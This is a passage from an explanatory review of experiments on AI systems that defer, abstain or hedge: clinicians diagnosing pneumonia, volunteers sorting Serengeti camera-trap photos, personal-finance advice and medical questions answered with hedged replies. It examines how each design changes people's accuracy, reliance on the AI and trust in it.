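Patients on whom this AI defers have a 21% chance of having pneumonia, about twice the average, so a deferral is a reason to examine the patient more closely. If missing a case is nine times as harmful as treating someone needlessly, treating does less harm than waiting once the chance of pneumonia exceeds 10%, and 21% is well above that. Clinicians could learn this only if the hospital published how often deferred patients turned out to have pneumonia.

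Experience with decision-support software may help clinicians avoid missing treatments when the AI defers. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such software in practice, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI, and accuracy returned to its unaided level of 61%. Among the 181 who had not, the rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance because the groups were too small. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians, so these characteristics may explain the difference instead.

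Missed treatments rose by 10 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 11 among physicians. Length of training made more difference to accuracy. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who had shorter training, and by 10 among physicians. Withholding those predictions recovered 13 points for the first group and 2 for physicians.

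### Deferral on wildlife photographs

An earlier experiment found that people do better when they know the AI has deferred. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often set these cameras off, so conservationists need to sort empty pictures from those with an animal, which may be tiny or well hidden.

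The researchers chose a range of intermediate AI scores within which the AI would defer to a person. On about 150,000 test images, it deferred on 1,297. Its predictions were right for 97.8% of the images on which it did not defer and 57.7% of those on which it did. The researchers picked 80 of the deferred images, half of which the AI had predicted correctly, and showed them to 198 online volunteers. Each volunteer judged 20 images under each of four conditions, which varied whether a message said that the AI had deferred and whether it gave the AI's prediction.

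| Volunteers' accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the paper's averages. Telling volunteers that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by about 3 points, and showing them the AI's prediction lowered it by about 2.4. Both effects were statistically significant. Bondi and colleagues suspect that volunteers took the deferral as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder. They did not measure how long people looked at the images, so this explanation is a guess.

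Showing a prediction that is equally likely to be right or wrong can lower accuracy overall, because a right prediction has fewer people to persuade. When the AI was right, volunteers already agreed with it in 69.6% of judgments without seeing its prediction. When no message mentioned the deferral, seeing a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The benefit of deferral is also limited because volunteers tended to struggle with the same images as the AI. On images that the AI got wrong, volunteers who didn't see its prediction were right 50.5% of the time, no better than chance.

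The clinical experiment by Jabbour and colleagues assumed a more accurate selector than this one. If 58% of the predictions that a hospital's selector withheld were correct, it would have to withhold about 60 to catch the 25 wrong ones that they removed, and clinicians would also lose about 35 correct ones.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the volunteers improved while the clinicians undertreated because the two groups faced different numbers of decisions. Volunteers answered one question per photograph, so when the AI deferred, nothing else on the screen drew their attention, but clinicians saw scores for some conditions and a blank for others. Another plausible reason is that volunteers had to click on an answer whether or not the AI deferred, whereas a clinician in doubt could simply not prescribe.

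Extra effort may also help more with photographs than with clinical cases. A person who looks again may spot an animal on the horizon, but a clinician who rechecks the same X-ray and laboratory results may still not know what they mean. The clinicians did rate cases as harder when the AI deferred, with an average of 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI. But their treatment accuracy did not improve, so noticing that a case was difficult was evidently not enough to help them treat it correctly.

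The two sets of results may be compatible. Bondi and colleagues report accuracy but not how each message affected missed animals and false alarms separately, so readers cannot tell whether the deferral made volunteers more willing to say "no animal". The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters, and Bondi and colleagues did not expect their pattern to hold across other tasks and other people.

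### How declining affects the advice that follows

When an AI declines to advise on some cases, people may treat the advice it does give differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied this using personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or paying off debts. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good and the rest clearly worse. The analysis covered 455 people, who made eight decisions each. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

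For one group, the AI replied "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers picked at random from the third to the sixth. They told this group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help. For the other group, the AI always advised. On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups to switch to a good option they hadn't chosen, and the researchers counted how often people followed the advice.

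| Share of advice accepted | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who felt expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of the AI declining differed significantly between people who felt expert and people who did not (p = 0.016). Taken alone, the 5-point drop among those who did not feel expert could be due to chance. People's responses depended on how skilled they believed they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict how they responded.

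Abstention seems to have kept people who felt expert from becoming less receptive to the AI's advice, rather than made them more receptive. When their first choice was poor, those whose AI always advised took its advice 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later, while those whose AI had declined went from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because a confident person has to weigh each recommendation against their own view, and an AI that sometimes declines spares them part of that work. People who felt expert did report less effort when the AI declined (2.1 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale), while others reported no difference.

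The evidence for that explanation is modest. The researchers estimated that lower effort accounted for 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose among people who felt expert. Their statistical model assumed that any other effect of abstention was the same for everyone, so it could not detect another cause that applied only to people who felt expert. Participants also reported their effort after making all their decisions, when it could no longer affect those decisions.

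This experiment is informative because it chose at random which decisions went without advice. Normally, an AI that declines doubtful questions also gives better advice on the rest, so people might accept more of its advice because it is better. Here the advice was sound whenever it appeared, and both groups got the same kind of advice on the last two decisions. The difference between the groups therefore reflects how people respond to an AI that sometimes declines, together with the explanation they received for why it declined.

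Because the experiment included no bad advice, it can't show whether withholding bad advice protects anyone. Each abstention deprived people of a sound recommendation. Greater acceptance did no harm only because the recommendations were good, and it often didn't help either, since many people were switching from one good option to another. If some of the later advice had been wrong, people who had become more receptive might have accepted more of that too.

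The clinical experiment is a weak check on this with professionals. Where clinicians saw mostly correct predictions, their treatment accuracy was 83% if the AI deferred on other conditions and 81% if it never deferred. Wolczynski and colleagues would predict a difference in this direction for people who feel expert, but the difference is small, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test it.

### Whether abstaining damages an AI's reputation

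Companies may worry that customers will think less of a product that sometimes gives no answer. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people to label phrases from shoppers' descriptions as about a laptop or a jacket. Twenty phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". A simulated assistant always suggested the right label for clear phrases. For ambiguous phrases, it suggested the right label to one group, the wrong label to another and no label to a third.

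| Ambiguous phrases | Right label suggested | AI abstained | Wrong label suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 76% | 69% | 42% |
| Rated competence of the AI (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.58 | 5.75 |
| Rated trustworthiness of the AI (1–7) | 5.78 | 5.72 | 5.88 |

Compared with abstention, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 27 points, while a right one raised it by 7, a gain that could be due to chance. If these figures held for a real assistant, suggesting labels for ambiguous phrases would improve accuracy only if more than about 79% of the suggestions were right, and few systems would be that accurate on the cases they find hardest.

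Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that abstaining does not seem to damage a system's credibility, since trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. But the assistant that gave wrong labels got the highest trust rating, because nobody told participants which labels were right. More than half of those who saw wrong labels said the suggestions had not influenced them. The ratings therefore show that people failed to notice errors, not that they forgive an AI for abstaining. With about 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of trust. It had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people label a phrase differently when they know that an assistant has declined to label it.

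### A hedged answer or silence

An AI can also answer and say that it is unsure, as Yona and colleagues recommend. Kim, Liao and colleagues, in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), tested such hedges with 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up online. Most also saw replies presented as coming from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. They chose the questions so that half the replies were wrong. In one group, half the replies opened with words like "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half opened with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

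| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Hedges in the first person | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without AI never saw its replies but still gave the same answer 58.4% of the time, which shows how often people would have agreed with it anyway. The group without AI also had the highest accuracy, which is unsurprising because the AI was right only half the time.

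People who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale) than those who saw no hedges (3.25). That would worry a company, although it was a sensible reaction to this particular system.

Kim and colleagues attached the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges helped because people were too ready to agree with an AI that was wrong half the time. A breakdown by whether the reply was right shows where the gain came from:

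| Share answered correctly | AI's reply right | AI's reply wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI that sometimes hedged in the first person: replies without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| AI that sometimes hedged in the first person: replies with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |

Among people who saw first-person hedges, a hedge lowered accuracy by 3 points when the AI's reply was right and raised it by about 8 when the reply was wrong. At those rates, random hedging would stop improving accuracy once the AI was right about 74% of the time. People in this group also seem to have caught more of the wrong replies that had no hedge (43.6% compared with 33.0%), perhaps because the hedges on other replies had made them more careful. Hedging mainly on wrong replies should help more than hedging at random, but this experiment did not test that.

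The same breakdown allows a rough comparison between hedging and declining to answer, if people without AI stand in for people whose AI declined. Unhedged replies lead to more correct answers than declining only if the AI is right on more than about 75% of the questions concerned. For hedged replies, the threshold is about 53%, so declining is useful in fewer cases when the AI can hedge. These figures come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, and the clinical experiment suggests that people whose AI has declined may not behave like people who never had one.

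The photographs are a more direct test, because one message combined a hedge with a prediction: "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present." Volunteers who saw such messages were right about 59% of the time, compared with 61.9% for those told only that the AI had deferred. The AI was right on half of these images, so the small advantage of withholding its prediction is about what the medical figures suggest.

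The wording of a hedge can make it almost equivalent to silence. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports how often people relied on an answer depending on its opening words:

| Opening words | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These figures from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. Still, they differ strikingly from the medical experiment, where people agreed with 73.4% of the replies that began with a first-person hedge. Some of that agreement was coincidence, because people without AI often reached the same answer. But the medical replies also gave a detailed explanation with links to sources, and a fluent paragraph can easily outweigh a three-word hedge. A company that wants its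 hedges to work would have to test them together with the text that follows.

When an answer is probably wrong, as with the predictions withheld from the clinicians, withholding it still looks better than showing it with a hedge. When an answer is right perhaps two times in three, showing it with a hedge gives the person useful information. It might also reduce the undertreatment that Jabbour and colleagues observed, because "pneumonia possible, but uncertain" is harder to mistake for "no pneumonia" than a blank is. This is a guess, as their experiment had no hedged group. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers are a reason for caution, since they over-relied on the AI's verdict even when it came with a low confidence score. An AI that declines to give a verdict could still show the evidence it found.

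When errors have serious consequences, a hedge may matter more for what people do before answering than for the answer they choose. If a wrong answer lost nine points and a right answer earned one, people would need 90% accuracy to justify answering, and no group in the medical experiment came near that. Even people without AI would have lost about 1.6 points per question. Kim and colleagues made everyone answer yes or no, so participants whom the hedge had made doubtful could not decline, but they could look elsewhere. In the first-person group, the share who reported doing their own internet search rose from 23% for replies without a hedge to 34% for replies with one. Someone with a real medical question might similarly call a pharmacist.
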